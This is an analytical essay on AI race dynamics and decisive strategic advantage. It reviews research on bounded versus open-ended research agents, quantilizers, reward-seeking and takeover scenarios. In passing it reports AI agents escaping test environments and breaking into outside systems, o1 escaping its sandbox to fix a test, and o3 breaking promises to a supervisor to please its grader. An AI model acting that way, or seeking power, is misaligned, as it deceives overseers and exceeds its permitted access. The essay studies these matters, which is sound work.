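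Parrack uses OpenAI's experience to argue that a slower pace might not delay a developer's overall progress. Failed training runs, forced pauses and the cancelled release delayed the company by weeks to months, and in the summer its agents escaped from test environments and broke into outside systems. A steadier pace might have prevented some of these problems. But OpenAI could have had the same problems a few months later, and no comparable company has gone slowly enough to test this.

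### Too small a step, or too large a risk

Häggström accepts that longer waits would be better but objects that Amodei won't adopt them unless competitors do too. He thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that outcome, whatever its rivals do. Lifland likes the idea of waiting periods but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much too short for that, so he wants a pause as soon as possible and an attempt to negotiate an international agreement. Amodei hopes that slowing down could gain "an extra year or two", but Gould and Bostock find that a 60-day wait would gain about four months.

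Others worry that a leading developer that waits would lose its lead. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, argues that companies need a lead to be cautious, for example by monitoring more closely or delaying when something looks dangerous. He expects that if the leading companies paused, the trailing ones would catch up and everyone would take more risks. Scott Alexander, a widely read blogger on AI, makes a related case against what he calls SURA, short for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness". According to the software developer Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, Alexander wants to keep open a plan in which careful companies build as long a lead as they can and then use it to work on safety. Buterin replies that in practice this is the same as racing in the belief that you are the good side. According to a passage quoted in Pace (2026), *Better Analogies to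 Joining the AI Race*, Alexander's first choice is a pause by everyone, and his second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies.

Decker's objection applies much better to an open-ended pause than to a 14-day wait, after which a company with a three-month lead would still be about two months ahead. The objection also supports using some of the lead for caution at some point, since a lead never used that way makes nobody safer. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) makes a different criticism, that Anthropic induces other companies to race by racing to stay in front, so its speed creates part of the threat that justifies it.

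Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes a way to limit the loss. A leading company would stop its capabilities research, move the staff to safety and products, and resume if other developers did not follow. A single pause shortens the company's lead by at most the length of the pause, so a company three months ahead could stop completely for six weeks and still be in front. Irving acknowledges that it is difficult to decide when the attempt has failed. Rivals may claim to have slowed down while continuing in private, and the company would have to decide whether to resume based on evidence that its own researchers could interpret either way.

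## Does the race require research agents with unlimited goals?

A developer can race without giving its research agents unlimited goals, because an agent can be highly capable and still have a goal it can finish. Suppose a developer tells an agent to train a new model design at five sizes, plot the results and report back. A more capable agent will do this faster and with fewer mistakes, but it is still finished once it has delivered the report.

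Managers, or a simple program with a list of jobs, can give the agent a new job each time it finishes one, so the research can continue indefinitely even though each job ends.

A finite target is not enough to make an agent stop. An agent that wants to be as sure as possible that its report is correct can always check once more, or look for extra chips to check with. The instructions therefore have to limit both its effort, for instance to 500 chip-hours, and the means it may use. *Tools want to become agents* recalls an older slogan, "satisficers want to become maximisers". An agent that accepts any plan above a set standard has no reason to reject a plan that works by building a second agent with unlimited goals.

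Some researchers are trying to train agents directly to have limited goals. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2025) trained simple agents in small grid worlds containing coins and a button that delayed shutdown. The reward function favored agents that collected coins effectively in the time available and had no preference about how long that time was. Collecting coins in a grid is very far from AI research, but being effective at a task doesn't conflict in principle with being indifferent to when shutdown comes.

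### Standards set against a rival

A satisficing agent can behave like a maximizing one if its target depends on a competitor's performance. Suppose two companies each tell their agents to keep their own model 10% better than the other's. If *A* and *B* are the models' performance levels, both companies' agents can stop only if *A* ≥ 1.1*B* and *B* ≥ 1.1*A*. Together these require *A* ≥ 1.21*A*, which is impossible for any positive level. If the companies take turns moving 10% ahead of each other, the better model's performance rises by a factor of 6.7 in 20 turns, and one company's agents still haven't met their target.

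The escalation depends on both companies' standards. If one company is content at level 100, the agents of a rival that wants a 10% lead stop at 110. If each company only wants to be at least as good as the other, both can stop as soon as they are equal. Even this milder standard is unstable, because companies use their best models internally before releasing them. Agents that assume the rival is 10% ahead of its public model will aim 10% higher than that model, and the rival's agents may do the same.

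A relative standard also gives an agent a reason to hold the rival back, since the ratio improves whether its own model gets better or the rival's gets worse. A target such as cutting training costs by 20% creates no such incentive.

A company can compete without giving its research agents the goal of outdoing rivals. Its managers can track the rivals' progress and use it to set fixed targets, and the agents stop when they reach them. This can leave the agents idle between targets. If managers set a target every four weeks and the agents reach it in three, the agents are idle a quarter of the time unless the company has other work ready.

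### Why competition favors agents over tools

Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* gives the best-known argument that competition favors AI systems that act on their own. A tool AI in this sense only answers questions, and people decide what to do with the answers, whereas an agent AI takes the actions itself.

Part of the argument is economic. By Amdahl's law, if a human overseer causes half the delay in a trading decision, speeding up the rest of the process can at most double the overall speed. The overseer may also make the results worse. In advanced chess, where people play with the help of programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. From around 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

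The other part, which Branwen considers more important, is that systems that act also learn better. They can choose which data to learn from, how long to think about a problem and which experiment to try next. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, first learned to predict human moves, which took it to professional level. It then became superhuman by playing against itself.

These are good reasons to let an AI system run experiments instead of only recommending them, but much weaker reasons to give it an unlimited goal. Some of the essay's own examples have a stopping point. A medical trial that examines its results as they arrive can often finish with a fraction of the usual number of patients, because it stops once the evidence is strong enough. A network that uses more computation on hard questions also needs a criterion for when to stop.

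Branwen also argues that an agent can always match a tool, because it can choose not to act when action doesn't help. This reasoning doesn't extend to agents with unlimited goals, because an agent that always wants a slightly better result on its current project has a reason to keep using chips that the developer needs for another project.

Developers do have an economic reason to give agents longer jobs. An agent that works for two hours and then waits an hour for its next instruction is idle a third of the time. If it becomes 20 times as fast and the wait stays the same, it is idle 91% of the time. Developers will therefore want to hand over weeks of loosely specified work at once. Such a job can still have a budget and an end date, but the agent makes many more decisions without a person checking them.

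### What varied training selects for

Developers may not get agents with the goals they ask for. *Aren't AIs just tools?* argues that engineers can't make an AI system docile just by wanting it to be, and that systems tend to become more driven as training makes them more effective. Its examples include OpenAI's o1, which escaped its test environment to fix a broken test.

The best evidence on how training changes what models pursue concerns reward-seeking. A reward-seeking model works out what will be rewarded by its grader, the process that scores its answers, and acts accordingly. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) distinguishes this from reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. For example, a model is seeking reward without hacking it if it considers cheating on a test but decides against it because the grader would notice.

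Such a habit can spread even if nobody rewards it directly. Suppose half of a model's attempts at a task include reasoning about the grader, and these succeed 60% of the time, while the rest succeed 50% of the time. If training makes each kind of attempt more common in proportion to its successes, the share that reasons about the grader rises from 50% to about 55% in one round. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tracks such traits with the Price equation, which the geneticist George Price devised to describe natural selection.

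Variety in training can strengthen the effect. If 10,000 rounds of training are spread evenly over 10 kinds of task, a trick that works on only one kind gets 1,000 rounds of practice. With 1,000 kinds of task, it gets only 10. Working out what the grader will reward is useful on every task, so that habit gets 10,000 rounds of practice either way. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, develops a mathematical framework for such pressures and predicts that, for the same amount of compute, more varied training favors strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking.

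An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, leads to a similar hypothesis. In the model, reward-seeking can start out extremely rare and still dominate by the end if training is varied enough. A reader's comment on the post adds that what an AI learns about graders in one environment must carry over to others more easily than the AI can learn the skills specific to each environment.

A general research agent needs practice at many kinds of work. A developer that trains its agents more broadly to get ahead in the race may unintentionally make them more inclined to please graders.

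In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues looked for this tendency in versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single training run, before any safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task at all costs and company leaders who wanted honesty. The other copy's documents swapped what the grader rewarded and what the leaders wanted. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

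| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward completion | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference between the two copies grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late version could be very honest or very dishonest, depending on what it believed would score well. On 14 coding tests, later versions also followed the grader's supposed style preferences more, while their choices between other authorities, such as users and company leaders, changed comparatively little.

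The experiment supports the claim that more reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking. It is weaker evidence about the effect of variety in training, because it compared versions trained for different lengths of time rather than a narrow training program with a broad one.

The effect also doesn't appear in every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried and failed to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* found that a tendency to cheat on coding problems spread readily to new problems in OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models but much less in Alibaba's Qwen 3 models. Meinke, who worked on both Apollo papers, nevertheless thinks today's models have fairly consistently become reward-seekers.

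Even if he is right, a reward-seeker need not have an unlimited goal. According to Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, the classic reward-seeker wants a high reward on the current episode, meaning the task it is working on. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* says it is quite plausible that developers could satisfy such wants with few resources, which would give the model less to gain from taking power from them. But a model might also please its graders to protect some larger aim, and Højmark and colleagues do not try to distinguish the two cases.

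Either kind can damage research. When the grader is imperfect, a reward-seeking agent has an incentive to produce experiments that look successful but may teach the developer nothing.

### Bounded services and an AI without goals

Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes how AI research could become largely automated without any open-ended agent. Drexler treats AI development as a collection of services, each with a defined task and limited resources. One might prepare training data, another propose model designs and a third test the results. The output of these services is used to improve them, so the research is recursive even though no single system is designed to improve itself.

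Drexler expects specialized services to win in the market despite the benefits of agency, and Branwen disagrees. For AI research, much depends on how much is lost by dividing up the work. An agent that has run 50 experiments may have learned things it didn't put in its reports, and a new service would have to rediscover them. If written notes can capture most of what the agent learned, a series of bounded jobs should work nearly as well as one long job.

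Even competitive services wouldn't prevent someone from building an open-ended agent. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* points out that anyone who can build a safe agent from such tools can probably build an unsafe one the same way. It also quotes Drexler as assuming that concerns about agents are important.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would have no goals in the world. One part would generate theories to explain observations, and another would use those theories to answer questions and say how uncertain its answers are. If asked whether a new training method would beat the current one, the system would give a probability. A developer could use many such answers to choose the experiment likely to resolve the most uncertainty, then have people or simpler software run it.

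Choosing experiments can already be separated from running them to some extent, since the TasteVal tests gave the two jobs to different systems. But Branwen's argument about learning is a serious problem for a system that never acts, because such a system can improve only from data that others collect. Bengio and colleagues offered a research plan rather than a working system that competes with the leading agents.

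Asking such a system for plans instead of predictions also creates a problem. *Tools want to become agents* argues that the best plan will use the controller's resources as effectively as possible, and that the most effective resource may be the AI itself. A tool asked for the fastest route to a better model might therefore recommend that its owner turn it into an agent. The owner can refuse, but would be tempted to agree in a race.

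### What a quantilizer gives up

The quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor described in *Quantilizers* (2016), falls between an agent that always takes the highest-scoring option and one that accepts any adequate option. It ranks a set of ordinary options by score and picks at random from a top fraction, *q*. If *q* is 10% and there are 1,000 proposed experiments, it picks one of the best 100.

The table shows the average merit of the chosen experiment, in standard deviations above the average proposal, assuming merit is normally distributed. It covers three cases: every score is accurate, every score contains a normally distributed error with the same standard deviation as merit, or ten scores are spuriously high regardless of merit and the rest are accurate.

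| Rule for choosing one experiment | Accurate scores | Normal errors in every score | Ten spuriously high scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 3.24 | 2.29 | 0 |
| Random pick from the top 1% | 2.65 | 1.87 | 0 |
| Random pick from the top 10% | 1.75 | 1.24 | 1.62 |
| Random pick from the top half | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.79 |

Caution slows research when the scores are accurate. If an average experiment adds nothing and progress is proportional to merit above the average, the 10% quantilizer makes 54% as much progress as an agent that always picks the best experiment. In the growth equation, this permanently lowers the agents' productivity, so the developer would take about 1.85 times as long to reach any given level. Normally distributed errors in the scores reduce both agents' progress by the same 29%, so picking the highest-scoring experiment is still best.

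The loss is smaller if the developer can run several experiments. With ten runs, the best experiment found by a quantilizer that never picks the same one twice has a merit of about 2.5 on average, compared with 3.24 for the agent that takes the top ten. With 100 runs, both agents test the same 100 experiments, so there is no loss. Quantilizing therefore loses the most merit when the developer can make only one choice, such as the design for a final training run.

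The ten spurious scores reverse the ranking. They might come from test answers that leaked into the training data, or from a bug in the scoring code. The agent that takes the highest score always picks one of them, and on average it does no better than choosing at random. The quantilizer picks one only a tenth of the time.

This is a simple case of errors with heavy tails, meaning that huge errors are much more common than under a normal distribution. If merit is normally distributed, an extremely high score is more likely to come from a huge error than from a brilliant idea. With more proposals to compare, the winner is increasingly likely to owe its score to a huge error, and its expected merit falls back towards the average.

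Taylor proposed quantilizers mainly for safety. On average, a quantilizer does at most 1/*q* times as much harm as a random pick from the same options, even if the score ignores the harm. If one proposal in 1,000 has a disastrous side effect, a 10% quantilizer picks it at most 1% of the time, while an agent that always takes the top score might pick it every time. The protection weakens with repetition, since a 1% risk on each of 100 independent choices gives a 63% chance of at least one disaster.

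A quantilizer also fails if 100 or more of the 1,000 scores are spuriously high, because the whole top tenth is then worthless. A developer can often do better by testing the leading proposals again in a different way. In the example with ten spurious scores, an accurate second test of the top 20 would expose all ten and leave the best genuine experiment, with a merit of about 3.24. Hard selection would then regain its advantage, but it would require 20 extra tests.

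Reward-seeking agents must not be able to anticipate the second test. Otherwise they may learn to propose experiments that do well on both tests, and the same errors will get past both.

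## Would a research lead be decisive and permanent?

A developer that settles for weaker research agents loses for good only if some rival turns its research lead into lasting power. A lead large enough for this is a decisive strategic advantage, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in *Superintelligence* (2014) as technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. The level of advantage needed changes over time. According to the EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage*, a technology that could have been enough to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

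Bostrom compared the leads in past technology races. China kept the secret of silk production for more than 2,000 years, but in twentieth-century races the second country usually followed the first within months or a few years. The Soviet Union tested a nuclear bomb in August 1949, four years after the United States, and the United States launched a satellite in January 1958, four months after the Soviet Union.

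Bostrom concluded that whether a lead is decisive depends largely on the length of the takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If this takes days or weeks, the first project will probably finish before the second begins. If it takes decades, several projects will go through it at the same time. If it takes months to a few years, either outcome is possible. The leading AI companies are now a few months apart, so a takeoff of about a year would fall in this uncertain range.

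Even a clear lead may not be decisive. The United States was the only nuclear power for four years but did not dominate the Soviet Union. As late as 1948, it had fewer than 100 bombs and only slow bombers to deliver them. In KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online discussion of Bostrom's chapter, one reader thought that a surprise attack on Soviet cities, followed by rapid production of more bombs, might have given the United States control of the world. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing much of its territory and most of its industry in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few cities would not have crippled it.

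### Can one project outrun the rest of the world?

In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of superintelligence, debated whether a single AI project could outgrow everyone else. Hanson expected AI to advance through many small improvements that spread from team to team, so the whole world might speed up enormously without any team leaving the rest behind. Yudkowsky thought an AI system able to redesign itself could improve much faster than outsiders could copy it.

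Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, sided with Hanson in *Takeoff Speeds* (2018). He expects world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Growth would therefore reach about 19% a year well before it reached 100%. He reasons that someone will build a slightly worse system, with almost as much economic and military value, before anyone builds an extremely powerful one. The leader would then face rivals that also had powerful AI. Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that Christiano still sees about a one-in-three chance of a fast takeoff.

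In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a written exchange about the essay, Yudkowsky objected that a system with 95% of the technology need not have even 10% of the effect. Chimpanzees have most of the human brain design, but they don't build nuclear plants. Similarly, an AI system that could hide only 95% of what it was doing from its operators would have reason to behave well, while one that could hide everything might act against them. Christiano's essay answers the chimpanzee example by pointing out that evolution wasn't selecting for usefulness, whereas AI developers are, so their systems should become useful gradually. Yudkowsky replied that human evolution still shows that a small change in design can make many abilities possible at once.

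AI has so far developed more as Christiano expected, with useful systems at every stage and several companies close together. But a threshold could still lie ahead, and near a threshold the capability ratio is a poor guide to who has the advantage. If breaking into a rival's best-protected network takes a system at level 100, a leader at 100 can do it and a follower at 95 can't, although the leader is only 5% more advanced.

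In the discussion of Bostrom's chapter, Christiano also argued that a project with a $1 billion budget would still account for only a modest fraction of world output if it became 10,000 times as productive. With a 1,000-fold increase, it would still be smaller than the world's militaries.

The leading companies are much larger now. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending about $40 billion a year on compute and infrastructure. A thousandfold gain on that would be $40 trillion, roughly a third of world output. But making research agents a thousand times as productive wouldn't do the same for the rest of the company. Christiano also thought a company with that much economic power was more likely to have its assets seized by force than to seize other people's.

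### A modest lead in a fast race

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, accepts Christiano's forecast of something like the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed, but argues that one project could still become dominant. During the industrial era, a great power 30 years ahead could have conquered the world, since even the best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860. If technology advances 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of about four months to three years should give the same advantage as those 30 years. Kokotajlo thought a project could build such a lead by keeping its own discoveries secret while using everyone else's published ones, and put the chance that one could become dominant at 30% or more.

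The 1991 Gulf War is a more recent example of what a technological lead can do. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost only 292 people. *The free world must prevail*, a chapter of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024), attributes this to a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology. However, Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and defeating one country is much easier than dominating all of them.

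Kokotajlo withdrew the central argument in 2021, in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had confused a lead measured in secret ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose a company has 30 secret ideas and its rivals acquire 30 new ideas a year, so the company is one year ahead. If research everywhere becomes ten times as fast, rivals acquire 300 ideas a year, and the same 30 secret ideas put the company only five weeks ahead. It would need 300 to stay a year ahead.

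A reader of the review asked whether dominance might depend on the lead in ideas instead of the lead in time, and Kokotajlo replied that it might. In the example, a 30-year lead at the old pace is 900 secret ideas. At ten times the pace, the required lead shrinks to three years but is still 900 ideas. If dominance does depend on ideas, a general speedup doesn't bring the company closer to it, because the company still needs thirty times as many secret ideas as it has.

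This correction matters most when progress is largely public. In Kokotajlo's example, a leader finds only 10% of its new ideas itself and gets the other 90% from public discoveries. If each developer instead relies on its own research, the time lead stays constant, as in the growth equation. A three-month lead at ten times the old pace then equals two and a half years of progress at the old pace. AI research is somewhere between these cases, since leading companies hide many of their methods but followers still copy a lot. Kokotajlo guessed that doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the beginning of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough to give a company a decisive advantage.

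Christiano agreed that a major country could pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war easily, but he doubted that a company could. Kokotajlo answered that a company might gain control of its government through AI-assisted lobbying and activism, without having to fight it.

### What economists' models of research races assume

*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983), by Drew Fudenberg, Richard Gilbert, Joseph Stiglitz and Jean Tirole, models firms that gain research experience over time and compete for a single patent. If each firm can see the other's progress and the patent is worth too little to pay for two full research programs, even a tiny lead can settle the race. The leader can match any extra effort by the follower and stay in front, so the follower gives up, and the leader can then slow down.

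Competition returns if the follower has a chance to leapfrog, meaning to overtake before the leader can respond. This can happen when the leader learns of the follower's progress only after a delay. It can also happen when the research has several stages with uncertain results, because a lucky follower may finish an important stage first.

Luck matters more in Christopher Harris and John Vickers's *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987). In their model, two competitors each have to make a series of advances, and effort raises the chance of each advance without guaranteeing it. The leader tries harder than the follower, and both try harder when the gap is small. A follower that has fallen far behind needs a long run of successes to win, so each success is worth less to it. Leads therefore tend to grow even though research is equally difficult for both sides.

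Step-by-step models give followers a better chance. *Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation* (2001), by Aghion, Harris, Howitt and Vickers, describes industries in which a follower must catch up with the leader's technology before it can take the lead. Both firms keep selling products throughout, so there is no final prize. When firms are level, competition gives them a strong reason to innovate, because getting ahead lets them escape it. A little imitation usually speeds up progress by bringing firms level more often, but too much removes the reward for innovating.

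A simplified model shows why a lead need not last. Suppose neither of two firms can get more than one step ahead. When they are level, each makes an advance once a year on average, so one of them takes the lead after about six months. If the follower then takes three months on average to catch up, the firms are level two thirds of the time, and whenever they are level, either may be the next to lead.

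Which result applies to AI depends on how well the assumptions fit:

| Assumption | How well it fits recursive AI R&D |
|---|---|
| Only one firm gets the prize (Fudenberg and colleagues, Harris and Vickers) | Poorly at present, because several companies sell models; well if the first to reach some level can shut out the rest |
| Firms can see each other's progress (needed for a tiny lead to settle the race) | Partly: they can test released models but not internal ones |
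| Followers have to catch up before they can lead (Aghion and colleagues) | Partly: they copy known methods, but a new method might let them skip a step |
| Being ahead doesn't make further research cheaper (all three models) | Poorly, because better models are also better research agents |

The last assumption matters most. If the leader's agents do twice as much research for the same money, the leader can match the follower's progress at half the cost. Followers should then give up sooner than in the models. Secrecy helps followers, because a leader that can't see its rivals' internal AI models may respond too late. Investors also keep some followers in the race by paying for research that the followers' sales could not support.

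The 1983 model suggests that a leader can sometimes safely settle for good-enough agents, as long as it can see a challenge coming and switch to better ones in time. A developer that has forgotten how to build better agents, or can't get the chips to run them, no longer has that option.

### Do markets eliminate developers that settle?

Even if settling leaves a developer behind, competition may push it to improve rather than drive it out of business. In *Satisficing, Selection, and the Innovating Remnant* (1971), the economist Sidney Winter models firms that keep their methods while profits are satisfactory and look for new ones when profits fall short. Firms with better methods expand, which pushes down prices. The firms that settled then start losing money and have to look for better methods. The market can eventually look as if every firm had maximized profit from the start, provided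 that a minority, the "innovating remnant", keeps trying new methods even when profits are satisfactory.

An AI developer might go through the same process, using last year's agents until customers start to leave and then upgrading. It would lose some time and money by settling, but the loss would be permanent only if it could no longer catch up when it began to try. As long as it can download an open-weight model a few months behind the frontier, it can improve its agents quickly. But it has less time to react if the leader's technology improves fourfold in three months.

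*Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis* (1999), by Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner, presents a model in which firms that maximize profit for their owners eventually fail, while some firms that don't can survive forever. To maximize the value of payments to its owners, a firm pays out cash above a certain level. This limits its reserve, which a run of bad luck eventually uses up.

Suppose a firm starts with five units of cash and each month has a 60% chance of gaining one unit and a 40% chance of losing one. If its owners take out everything above five units, it is certain to go bankrupt eventually. If they take out nothing, it has an 87% chance of never going bankrupt. A cautious developer with large reserves could survive a failed training run or a fall in investment that ruins a more aggressive rival.

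However, a firm's bad luck in Dutta and Radner's model comes from its own business. A rival with far better technology could take most of a cautious developer's customers, and then even large reserves would only postpone bankruptcy. The model also leaves out influence. A developer could stay in business for decades with a small market share while another company made the important decisions.

### What happens if AI reaches a ceiling

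A ceiling on capability would eventually erase a lead in technology. Suppose AI can't exceed a level of 1,000. The leader starts at level 1 and doubles its level every month until it nears the ceiling, where progress slows. The follower takes the same path three months later.

| Month | Leader's level | Follower's level | Capability ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.9 | 1 | 7.9 |
| 6 | 60 | 7.9 | 7.6 |
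| 9 | 339 | 60 | 5.6 |
| 12 | 804 | 339 | 2.4 |
| 15 | 970 | 804 | 1.2 |
| 18 | 996 | 970 | 1.03 |

The follower is three months behind throughout, which matters a great deal at first but hardly at all by month 18. The leader is at least twice as advanced for the first twelve and a half months, much longer than its three-month lead. To make its advantage permanent, it has to use that period to get something the follower can't get later.

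A research lead could have a lasting effect through computing power, because a developer with more chips could still do more after both had reached the ceiling on software. Suppose two developers each start with a million chips, and three million new ones go on sale during the first year. If the leader's better products earn it enough to buy 2.5 million of them and the follower buys the rest, the leader ends the year with 3.5 million chips and the follower with 1.5 million. Once their software is equally good, the leader can still run about 2.3 times as many copies of it.

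*Decisive Economic Advantage* makes this kind of argument with a model of a leader and a follower that compete in AI capabilities, economic use of AI and computing infrastructure. The gap in capabilities can close while the gaps in economic use and infrastructure keep growing. But a lead in chips isn't necessarily permanent either, because chips wear out and a follower with equally good software can compete for the next generation on more equal terms. To stay ahead, the leader must earn enough from its extra chips to keep buying a larger share of new ones.

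The leader could also use its advantage to obtain a legal monopoly, gain control of a government or disable its rivals' data centers. Any of these could outlast the technical lead. Cunningham and colleagues warn that rapid technological change might temporarily increase the power of political elites, who could use it to capture institutions.

How quickly the leader can act is as important as how far ahead it is. *The polarity problem draft* starts from the idea that one AI system is more likely to become dominant if it gains power quickly relative to the delay before the next system arrives, though it later qualifies this. A follower three months behind would have time to respond if taking control required two years of construction, but might not if it required only a week of computer attacks.

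### Does research skill carry over to other abilities?

A leader in AI research would gain little power if its systems were good only at AI research. In Cunningham and colleagues' model of narrow and broad capabilities, algorithmic progress can accelerate while progress in broad capabilities slows.

Whether broad capabilities accelerate too depends on the pass-through, the percentage gain in broad capability for each 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency. Suppose the feedback exponent is 1.2, so the growth rate of efficiency rises by 0.2% for every 1% gain in efficiency. If the pass-through falls by 0.3% for the same 1% gain, the growth rate of broad capability falls by 0.1%. After a hundredfold gain in efficiency, efficiency is growing 2.5 times as fast as at the start, but broad capability is growing only 0.63 times as fast. The paper suggests this could happen if developers lacked the data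 to train AI for other kinds of work.

*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) similarly argues that automating AI R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Agents that improve AI by raising its test scores may make it better at the tests without improving it as much at anything else.

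There is some evidence of such a gap. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a growing difference between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. In their first evaluation of whether agents can do open-ended AI research, which they plan to repeat with newer models, frontier agents wrote papers that expert reviewers clearly rejected. This result is compatible with agents speeding up research, which METR judged they were already doing at Anthropic.

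A narrow lead could still be dangerous. Agents are likely to improve fastest at tasks whose results are easy to check, and hacking is one of them. A developer whose agents were mediocre at business strategy but far better than anyone else's at finding security flaws might be able to steal its rivals' models or sabotage their training runs.

Narrow progress could also quickly become broad. Cunningham and colleagues mention that an AI system trying to improve benchmark scores might discover how to learn from far fewer examples, or how to keep learning while in use. A leader with only a narrow lead could then gain a broad one before its rivals noticed the change.

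### How quickly ability becomes power

Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to transform society, but they think the speed of human and organizational change will limit the pace more than AI's capabilities will. In medicine, for example, AI might design new drugs much faster, but clinical trials would still take years unless regulators and researchers found better ways to test them. An earlier essay by two of them, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), points out that in some fields the use of AI lags decades behind its invention, and that safety is a major reason.

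If this is right, a lead of a few months may bring little power before the follower catches up. Suppose the leader's AI designs a much better military drone, and its factories need 18 months to build 10,000 of them. A follower with equally good factories gets the design three months later. Six months after the leader starts production, it has 3,333 drones and the follower has half as many. When the leader finishes, the follower has 8,333, so the leader's advantage has shrunk to 20%. The leader would have to attack early, with a small force, to get much out of its head start.

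Slow adoption by organizations would not protect rivals from every use of AI. Once a cyberattack works, the attacker can copy it thousands of times without building a factory. A military in wartime may also accept risks that a hospital would refuse. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky expects economic growth to look normal until an AI system becomes capable enough to bypass human institutions altogether. If so, slow adoption before that point would not show that rivals had time to respond.

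Cunningham and colleagues warn that even small gaps in technical skill between AI developers could lead to large gaps in power, and ask readers to imagine Anthropic or the American government with far greater capabilities than everyone else. They don't calculate how large a technical gap would be enough to cause this. Their warning assumes that the acceleration extends to capabilities that matter outside research.

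A larger research lead might provoke rivals to attack before the leader can use its advantage. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) points out that the case for an American race to superintelligence assumes that superintelligence would provide a decisive military advantage. If other countries believe this too, they have reason to stop the leader by sabotage or war while they still can. The paper argues that the race is therefore extremely dangerous on its own assumptions, and that it would also increase the risks of losing control of the AI and undermining liberal democracy.

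The leader might also choose not to dominate anyone. Bostrom attributes past restraint partly to people being averse to risk and content with less than everything. In a discussion of the chapter, one reader argued that the United States would probably have refused a gamble with equal odds of world domination and its own destruction, while an AI system without this aversion to risk might accept. A leader with limited aims could leave a slower developer free to catch up. But Kokotajlo describes a developer that refrains from taking over the world and uses its lead to help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorized AI projects. Such a ban could shut out a slower developer permanently.
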